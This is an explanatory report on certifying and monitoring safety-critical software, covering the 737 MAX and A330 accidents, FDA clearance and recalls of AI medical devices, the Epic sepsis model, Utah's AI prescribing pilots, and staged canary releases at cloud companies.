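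Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed regulators about MCAS and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the system, but objects to how it did so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, foreign regulators and NASA, reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. Separate groups at the FAA had received fragments of information about MCAS, which made it difficult for anyone to understand the whole system. The panel believed that, with full details, the FAA would have required a special review, which would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's controls.

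### The requirement was wrong

MCAS worked as specified. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes the crashes to failures of safety culture, requirements engineering and independent verification, rather than to a coding error as such. Bloomfield and Rushby call them an egregious example of poor requirements validation, because nobody had addressed the likelihood and dangers of a single faulty sensor.

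The requirements were also inconsistent. Boeing's own document for MCAS stated that the system must not interfere with a pilot's recovery from a dive, but the House committee concluded that MCAS broke this rule. The detailed design contradicted a sound safety aim. Rushby had identified this gap between the requirements for a whole system and those for its software as a weak point in 2011.

A fault on the 737 MAX makes Bloomfield and Rushby's "no accidents" claim about software verification slightly too strong. The aircraft should have warned pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that the display software did not meet this requirement, because the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing had known since 2017, but judged that the fault did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later update. The fault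 did not push the nose down, but Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the first crash, because a warning could have led mechanics to the bad sensor.

### Why the fleet kept flying

The 737 MAX entered passenger service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months without a fatal accident. On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air aircraft with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely in Jakarta. They did not mention the shaking control column or their use of the cut-off switches in their written report, so the mechanics did not find the cause.

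The aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 and bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. Its pilots had cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as instructions issued after the first crash advised, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

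In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA analysts calculated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if MCAS was not corrected. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said at a hearing a year later that even this figure assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. It relied on an emergency directive, issued on 7 November 2018, that reminded pilots how to handle a stabiliser moving on its own. The directive did not mention MCAS, which Boeing first described to all operators three days later.

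The FAA's estimate of 15 accidents over a 45-year service life amounts to one every three years. At that average rate, the chance of a second crash within 132 days of the first, as happened, was about 11%. It should have been even lower, because airlines had received only a fraction of the aircraft they would eventually fly. The FAA may have been unlucky, but more likely its estimate was too low. Even if the estimate was right, no regulator would have accepted that risk before certification.

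Investigators had already noticed the failure, so more exposure or better monitoring would have added little, but nobody acted in time to prevent the second crash. China grounded its 737 MAX fleet the day after that crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

The FAA had acted faster with an earlier Boeing aircraft. In January 2013, after batteries on two 787 Dreamliners produced smoke or fire within weeks of each other, it grounded every 787 before anyone had died. Certification had missed that fault too, despite 200,000 hours of work on the aircraft. Yet during certification an FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel box, according to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer whose testimony the House committee cites. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who considered the box unnecessary. The FAA required it after the grounding.

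### Qantas flight 72

Anyone who asked what a single broken sensor would do could have seen the fault in the 737 MAX's design. The fault that injured passengers on Qantas flight 72 was much harder to foresee.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down. It did so again less than three minutes later. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The pilots made an emergency landing at Learmonth, Western Australia.

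The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to two problems. The first was that one of the aircraft's three units for measuring its speed, altitude and angle of attack had begun to send brief false readings, or "spikes". The second was a flaw in how the flight control computers handled them. When a reading jumped, the computers were designed to ignore it for 1.2 seconds and use the last good value. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they treated it as valid, wrongly detected an approaching stall and pushed the nose down.

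The Bureau found only three cases of this spike pattern in more than 128 million hours of operation by units of that type. The flaw in the computers had caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours of the A330 and the related A340. A certification programme of 3,000 flight hours would have had about a one in 10,000 chance of encountering such a dive. A staged release would have done little better, because 100 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year would need 70 years to accumulate 28 million hours.

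One dive in 28 million hours is also within the usual limit for a hazardous failure, which is one in 10 million hours, although a single event is not enough to estimate a reliable rate. Regulations permit a few such failures during the life of a fleet. The flaw was still a design error, because nobody had intended the computers to accept a spike that arrived at the wrong moment.

Airbus made good use of service experience after the accident. Within days it told crews to switch off any measuring unit that behaved this way. In December 2008 the spikes appeared on another Qantas A330, whose crew followed the new procedure and returned safely to Perth. Airbus later changed the algorithm. The difference from the 737 MAX is partly luck, because the first dive on flight 72 happened high enough for the crew to recover.

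### The A320 recall of November 2025

A similar dive led Airbus to correct thousands of aircraft within weeks. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark lost height without any command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital.

Airbus traced the event to an "elevator aileron computer", which turns the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. On 28 November the company announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data this computer needs. The problem affected a recent version of the software. A high-energy particle can change a bit in a chip's memory, for instance from 0 to 1. Designers protect against this by checking data for errors. Solar activity was unremarkable on the day of the flight, and some physicists instead suspect a cosmic ray from outside the solar system.

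About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, needed correction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to act before each aircraft's next normal flight. Most aircraft needed a software rollback, which took a few hours, but some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed correction.

The quick repair was possible because a trusted earlier version existed, which Boeing did not have for MCAS. But the new Airbus version had already reached thousands of aircraft when its weakness appeared. A slower rollout would have left fewer aircraft to repair. It would also have left fewer hours in which the rare event could occur, so Airbus might have discovered the weakness later.

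### Approving machine-learned components

DO-178C does not suit machine-learned components, because tracing code to requirements reveals little about behaviour learned in training. MC/DC does not help either, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its numerical weights, not on yes-or-no decisions in its code.

EASA's guidance of March 2024 therefore also requires evidence about the data and the training. The applicant first defines the conditions in which the component will work, such as weather, light and runway type. It must then show that the data cover those conditions completely and in realistic proportions, and keep the final test data separate from the training data. Engineers verify the trained model, convert it into software for the aircraft's computer, and verify it again, since conversion can change its behaviour. The guidance also calls for explanations suited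 to the component's users, and for recorded data for monitoring it in service.

The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not those that act with little human control. In November 2025 EASA turned this approach into its first formal regulatory proposal on AI, with consultation open until February 2026.

The American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a more detailed standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The standard's first edition would apply to models that learn from labelled examples before installation and then stay fixed. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI also separates fixed models from those that keep learning in use. It recommends starting with applications where a failure would do little harm, which would bring an element of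 staged deployment into certification.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the same approach would be harder to apply to general-purpose models because the developer doesn't know where the model will operate and so cannot complete a hazard analysis. They argue that the companies building applications must do that work, and they criticise AI developers' safety frameworks for relying on red teams and adjustments to the model itself.

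One of their remedies is a "guard", a simpler component that engineers can verify thoroughly and that keeps the system within safe limits whatever the model does. Boeing's repaired MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, has such limits. It compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. None of these limits needs advanced technology, and Boeing could have included them in 2012 if its hazard analysis had identified the danger.

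## Medical software: what regulators clear and what is recalled

Aviation regulators examine how engineers designed and checked a system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires less for medical devices. For most of them, the manufacturer only has to compare its product with a similar one already on sale. Recalls of medical software, which the FDA lists publicly, therefore give some evidence of what this lighter form of certification misses.

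### Three routes to market

The route a product takes depends mainly on how risky it is and whether a similar one exists.

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show | Clinical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | Often none on new patients |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Safety and effectiveness in their own right | Depends on the device |
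| Premarket approval | High risk, such as many implants | Safety and effectiveness, to the strictest standard | Normally a clinical trial |

Nearly all AI-enabled devices take the 510(k) route, which doesn't require a trial on patients, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). For example, a company whose software marks possible tumours on lung scans can name an older tumour detector as its "predicate", run the new software on stored scans with known diagnoses, and show that it performs about as well as the predicate. This test measures how well the software reads those scans, but not whether radiologists act sensibly on the marks or whether patients live longer.

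The older detector may have reached the market by the same kind of comparison. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates in this way. Radiology accounts for 78% of those 1,357 devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that only half of AI devices had a reported clinical performance study when they were authorised, and that for a quarter, the manufacturer stated that no such study had been done. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% were randomised trials.

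### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply again. This is awkward for AI software, which a company may want to retrain several times a year. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a range of later changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

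In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it may make, assesses their risks and benefits, and sets out how it will collect new data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update. The company with the tumour detector might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the update only if the retrained software finds at least 92% of tumours in a separate set of scans. The company can release the update without another application if it passes this test, but the plan does not cover an update that fails or one that detects a different disease.

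The FDA thus approves the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. A clean record applies only to the version that was in use, so requiring each new version to pass its own test is a practical solution. But the manufacturer runs the test, and the plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw. If the test scans differ from those at the hospitals that will use the software, an update can pass and still perform worse than the version it replaces.

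### How the FDA monitors devices in use

After clearance, the FDA relies heavily on reports of problems. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, while doctors and nurses may report them voluntarily. This works best when a device visibly breaks. If software misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and whoever finds the tumour later may not connect the missed diagnosis to the software.

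In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) matched 903 AI devices, authorised up to August 2024, with the FDA's database of reports and with safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. For 22 of those, the researchers found no matching report or notice, so an outsider watching both sources would have had no warning. Some manufacturers may have found the fault through their own checks, and matching by name can miss reports.

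The FDA has acknowledged that it needs better methods for monitoring AI devices in use. In draft guidance of January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to plan how to do this monitoring. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the devices' performance in practice and detect a decline, but the request created no new duties. Ren and colleagues were still arguing for a unified system of surveillance in June 2026.

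### What the recall studies found

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a withdrawal from the market. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 events. Another 44 involved devices that worked slowly or stopped working, and most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

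Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The study counted each recall once for every device it covered, so a single fault could produce several early events. But an estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so even counted by device, about two-fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year.

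Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, medical specialty and period of clearance. Devices from public companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, though the study can't establish that. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

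The later study by Ren and colleagues found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. In the raw data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Holding other features constant, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device combining software with hardware had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

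Part of the raw difference therefore probably comes from other features of the devices. Hardware seems to matter most. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Some recalls of "AI-enabled" devices may have been unrelated to the AI.

Ren and colleagues also found that problems with use, such as staff not operating the software as its manufacturer expected, affected more of the recalled devices than any other kind of problem. A trial in a few hospitals could reveal such problems, but a test on stored scans cannot, because no doctor or nurse takes part.

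### What a recall count can show

Each recall is evidence that a fault got past clearance and that somebody noticed it later. The recall count therefore includes only some of the faults that certification missed, and it can't show what share of all faults certification caught.

The count also cannot measure how well monitoring works. A device without recalls may be sound, or it may have faults that nobody has noticed. Better monitoring would raise the number of recalls even if devices became no worse. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so the count excludes some faults that companies corrected quietly. Like most records of software faults, the data do not include usage. The count also does not separate recalls made before a serious injury from those made after one.

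The studies do not test staged deployment either. A cleared device can go on sale to every hospital at once, so the FDA's system monitors a full release. The early recalls do suggest that a limited release would have been useful, because many faults appeared within months and fewer patients would have been exposed to them if fewer hospitals had been using the devices. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Ren and colleagues suggest that a link between weak evidence and recalls would support a controlled introduction with closer monitoring. Both ideas would add a period of limited trust in the device to what is now a single clearance decision.

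### The Epic sepsis model

Some medical software has reached patients without even a 510(k) clearance. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A reliable warning would be valuable because early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model without FDA clearance, depending instead on Epic's own tests.

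The usual measure of such a model is the "area under the curve" (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. They compared its scores, updated every 15 minutes, with whether and when patients developed sepsis during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about eight stays for every sepsis case it found. Only 183 of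 the cases it found were patients whom doctors had failed to treat promptly, the group an alert would have helped most.

Differences between hospitals explain some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the outside tests cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. This is a case of shifted conditions, since the software's usefulness could depend on the hospital.

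But Epic had also measured something different. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team explains that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by reproducing that suspicion. These faults in the requirement would have remained even if every hospital had treated the same kinds of patients.

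A small trial could have revealed the problem. A hospital like Michigan's sees about 100 sepsis cases in two weeks. If a model detects only a third of cases, the rate measured in a sample of 100 will nearly always fall between 24% and 42%, which is far too low for a model that hospitals rely on. Hospitals had seen many more cases than that within months of adopting the software, but they lacked a reliable way to notice the failure. The absence of an alert could mean either a healthy patient or a missed case until someone compared the scores with later diagnoses.

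After publication, more than 100 healthcare organisations kept using the original version of the model and were still doing so in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Ninety-five organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients.

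Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems that had previously used the original to alert staff. The new version took over the alerts, while the original continued to score the same patients without alerting staff. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site.

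The sepsis tool still needs local testing. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. At those thresholds, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

The study also shows that software can be hard to judge after release. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis based partly on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. But an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

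Certification might have caught the faults in Epic's original model if the FDA had required tests at several independent hospitals and a sensible definition of sepsis. A 510(k) review based on Epic's own three sites and billing codes might well have let the model through. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which did go through FDA authorisation, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on outside patients. Its developers studied different patients, so the figure doesn't prove that it is better than Epic's model.

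### Drugs that passed clinical trials

Clinical trials are a much stricter test than most medical software now faces, but they still miss many safety problems in new drugs. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. Safety problems emerged after approval in 71 of them (32%). The FDA issued 61 boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, and 59 safety communications, and manufacturers withdrew three drugs.

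Drugs had a higher rate of safety events than AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled about 6%, but the drugs had been on the market far longer. Doctors also know to look for side effects and have a long-established system for reporting them. Most of the events were new warnings about drugs that remained useful, and only 1.4% of the drugs left the market.

The timing is more informative than the totals. Among drugs that had a safety event, the median time from approval to the first one was 4.2 years. Among the AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median time to a recall was about 15 months. Some of this difference arises because many of the devices were new, and their later faults had not yet had time to appear. But the difference also fits what we would expect from the two kinds of certification. The main trials of a drug usually involve fewer than 1,000 patients for six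 months or less, so they can find common, quick side effects but leave doctors to discover rare or delayed ones in practice. Most AI devices have not had such trials, so common faults are more likely to remain at release.

By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears in a trial of 1,000 patients could still affect as many as 3,000 people once a million take the drug. This limits what drug-style approval, which some people have proposed for AI, could achieve.

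### An AI that prescribes for acne

A pilot in Utah combines approval in advance with a staged release. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults there an AI that prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. The AI can then choose only from approved topical treatments, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains. Physicians, dermatologists and state officials reviewed the design before the launch.

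For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that this second stage ends at the 500th patient, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers about 500 patients beyond the first 100. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

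Even if the physicians find no errors, the AI's error rate could still be as high as about 3% when it starts to prescribe alone, after 100 cases, and about 0.6% when daily review ends, after 500. These are 95% upper bounds from the rule of three.

A perfect record is unlikely, though. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases is under 2%. Four disagreements in the first 100 cases would be typical, and would leave an upper bound of about 9%. Doctors also disagree with one another, so not every disagreement is an error, and someone has to decide which ones matter before the numbers are very informative.

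In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce set two tests for it in advance. Legion passes the first if physicians agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions, and the second if they agree with more than 99% of the next 1,000. It could pass the first with four disagreements, which would leave an upper bound of about 3.6% on the disagreement rate, and the second with nine, for a bound of about 1.6%. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away bad results, but these tests count trivial and dangerous disagreements equally.

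Utah's longest-running pilot of this kind has moved cautiously. Doctronic's AI began handling prescription renewals for 191 common drugs in January 2026, and the pilot was still in its first phase seven months later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks, according to slides from the State of Utah. The pilot nevertheless dropped one drug from its list, and the state arranged for outsiders to check the company's data. The early sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed it.

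Nolla's reviewers have a similar conflict of interest. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, belongs to the physician team overseeing the pilot, much as Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs for the FAA. The state receives monthly reports on the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also reduces the incentive to overlook harm by barring the company from disclaiming liability for injuries the AI causes.

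The contract states that it is not an endorsement of the technology, and it cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needed FDA review first. If it is, a state trial could take the place of a federal certification that never happened.

Acne is a sensible place to start, since a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting damage. Weekly check-ins with patients may also reveal slow treatment failures that a physician cannot see on the day of the prescription. Rare harms would be harder to detect. If one patient in 10,000 had a severe reaction that a doctor would have foreseen, the chance of seeing at least one such reaction among the first 500 patients would be about 5%.

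Most such reactions would therefore come after daily review had ended. If the weekly sample covered a hypothetical one in ten prescriptions, an average of ten patients would receive a given kind of bad prescription before a reviewer saw one. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner, but only if patients connected their reactions with the prescription.

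## Canary releases in cloud services: what they stop and what passes through

Like Utah's pilots, which let an AI treat a few hundred patients before doctors relax their checks, cloud companies release software in stages, but they do it many times a day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 300 releases a day on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Google attributes most of its incidents to changes in its software or settings, so such companies have good reason to try each change on a few machines first. Several of them have published detailed accounts of faults that got through.

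### How engineers run a canary release

The first group should be one in which a failure does little harm. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, gives new software to its own employees first, then to customers on its free plan, and then to growing shares of the rest, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). But the first users are not typical, so a fault in a feature that only large companies use may pass both early stages.

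Google warns against replacing the old version everywhere and comparing results before and after instead of using a control group, because usage changes constantly. After a Monday release, for example, engineers would be comparing a working day with a weekend. Even when the old and new versions run at the same time, one can affect the other. If they share a database and the new version overloads it, both slow down and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore also recommends checking the service against fixed limits.

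Early stages rely on obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that the first sample is large enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but too small to reveal subtle changes. Engineers look for those once 10% or 50% of users have the new version. Processor use is a poor measure because it may rise without affecting users. Google warns that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore the canary or switch it off.

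According to Spotify, this first stage usually lasts between a few hours and a day. A team that releases once a week can watch for longer, while one that releases 20 times a day has to be much quicker. It can't safely save time by running several canaries at once, because overlapping changes make it hard to tell which one caused a fault. If the system runs long jobs, such as encoding video, the canary must last at least as long as one job.

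Software often decides whether a canary release passes. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool built by Netflix and Google, suggests starting with a threshold score of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result, then adjusting both by experiment. Cloudflare's system can withdraw a failing release automatically. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that their company, CloudKitchens, puts more than 80% of its service releases through a canary. They expect companies to need such checks more as AI writes more of their code.

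### How Gandalf traces a fault to a release

According to Davidovich and Chamley, Waze estimates that canaries prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Microsoft has published much more detailed figures for Gandalf, a program it built to stop bad releases on Azure. Gandalf's main task is to work out which release caused a fault. This is hard because about 45% of Azure's clusters (groups of machines) received more than one update in a day, and machines also fail for reasons unrelated to updates.

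Gandalf first looks for anything unusual. It sorts error messages into types, uses the previous 30 days to forecast how often each type should occur, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then gives each recent update a score:

S = Σ wᵢ log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

Here Pᵢ is the number of machines that showed the fault within a given time of receiving the update, and B is the number that showed it in the 72 hours before the update. Gandalf uses four time limits: one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period since the update. Their weights, wᵢ, are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults that soon follow an update count most. If 40 machines fail within an hour of an update and none had failed beforehand, the fraction is 41 and the score is high. If 35 had failed beforehand, the fraction is 6/36, its logarithm is negative, and the update probably didn't cause the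 faults.

Gandalf also rules out an update as the cause of a fault if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received it. This check raised precision, the share of alarms that were correct, by 77%. Gandalf gradually gives older updates less weight, because the same error message may return later for a different reason. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases determines whether the fault affects enough machines and customers to justify stopping the release.

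The program makes a quick decision in about five minutes, using data from the hour before and the hour after each installation. A slower analysis takes about three hours and covers up to 30 days. Most catastrophic faults on Azure appear within the first hour, but the slower analysis caught a network update that crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after installation because its installer did not account for one version of the hardware.

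### What Gandalf caught in 2018

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that host customers' programs between January and November 2018, which they count as eight months of use. About one alarm in 13 was false (92.4% precision). Gandalf blocked 99.2% of the suspicious releases before they reached full production, and the rest soon afterwards. But some customers were using the pilot regions, so a release blocked there could still have affected them.

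The most common problems included updates that engineers had tested on the latest hardware and software, then installed on machines with different versions. Pre-release testing missed these faults because the conditions were different, but the staged release caught them. This is direct evidence that a canary can catch failures caused by a change in conditions.

The figures for recall, the share of bad releases caught, are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues report 100% for the host machines, but they mean only that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. A release that did minor harm, or harm nobody traced to it, would not lower the figure.

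The Gandalf paper reports a recall of 99.8% over more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that create and manage customers' machines. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, a recall of about 95% by the usual definition. The 99.8% figure appears to be the share of all releases in which Gandalf missed nothing. Gandalf missed one problem because the logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty software produced only a generic timeout.

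Gandalf also depended on people to specify which errors mattered. Developers could set the weight of each error type, and in early 2019 recall fell by 73% when Li and colleagues removed the adjustments for new types. People could also overrule Gandalf. When it stopped one update, the team responsible insisted that the errors were unrelated, and the release manager asked to let the update proceed. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, and the team then found that its update was at fault.

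These results come from Gandalf's own developers and describe Azure in 2018. More recent incidents show that tracing a fault to a release can still take hours. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure on 29 September 2026 in the Swedish region of Azure OpenAI, a service that gives customers access to AI models. An update cleared stored data at a busy time, which increased traffic to another service about twentyfold. Customers began to see failures at 10:03 UTC, but engineers did not connect them with the update until 16:30, half an hour after the service recovered.

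Automatic health checks made that outage longer. They restarted any copy of the service that could not reach its database, even though the database was healthy, which left fewer copies to handle the work. The next day, a health check failed in the opposite way during a gradual update of Azure's network gateways. It passed gateways before they had reloaded their settings, so the update moved on to the backup gateways too early and some customers lost their connections.

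### Four outages that canaries did not stop

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a data file that crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that it withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

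The underlying fault dated from February. A new detection feature was supposed to receive 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The tests, and the first four sets of detection rules that CrowdStrike released, accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never looked for it. One of the July rules required a specific value, so the program tried to read the missing piece, and Windows crashed.

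Each new version of CrowdStrike's program goes through Microsoft's certification tests for Windows, but with the data files that exist at the time, so those tests could not cover a file written months later. CrowdStrike also releases each version to its own staff and then to early adopters, and lets customers stay one or two versions behind. The data files skipped those stages and went to everyone at once. A canary release would very probably have caught the faulty file, because the crashes began almost immediately. CrowdStrike has since added staged release for data files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

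At Google Cloud, the faulty code did go through a staged release, according to the company's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduces in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May 2025 Google began adding new code, region by region, to the program that checks whether customers' requests are within their limits. The release did not expose the fault because the code would run only when a particular kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the system, which copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and the program crashed around the world.

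The code had run for two weeks before the condition that triggered the fault occurred. Google believes it would have caught the fault if a "feature flag", a switch for turning on new code one region at a time, had controlled the new check. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and used a built-in off switch to disable the code everywhere within 40. Some large regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded the database.

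Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to websites and applications, failed on 29 October 2025 because the fault appeared after the health checks. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that customers' changes to their settings pass through several stages, each with a health check, before reaching more than 200 sites, which at the time took five to ten minutes in total. That day, two versions of Microsoft's management software produced incompatible settings. The servers loaded them, reported success, and crashed later while deleting data they no longer needed. By then the settings had passed every check and spread worldwide.

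The same release had replaced the "last known good" copy of the settings that Microsoft kept for rollback, so restoring that copy would have restored the fault. The servers also had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours. InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live. Microsoft has since made its servers finish processing new settings before they report success, so that faults of this kind appear within ten seconds at each stage. It also lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes.

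Azure Front Door had a smaller outage three weeks earlier, on 9 October. In that case the checks blocked the bad settings, but engineers bypassed them during a manual clean-up.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a file for its bot detector, an AI model that estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a program. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it over a limit of 200. The software that read the file crashed instead of rejecting it, and much of the traffic through Cloudflare's network failed for about three hours.

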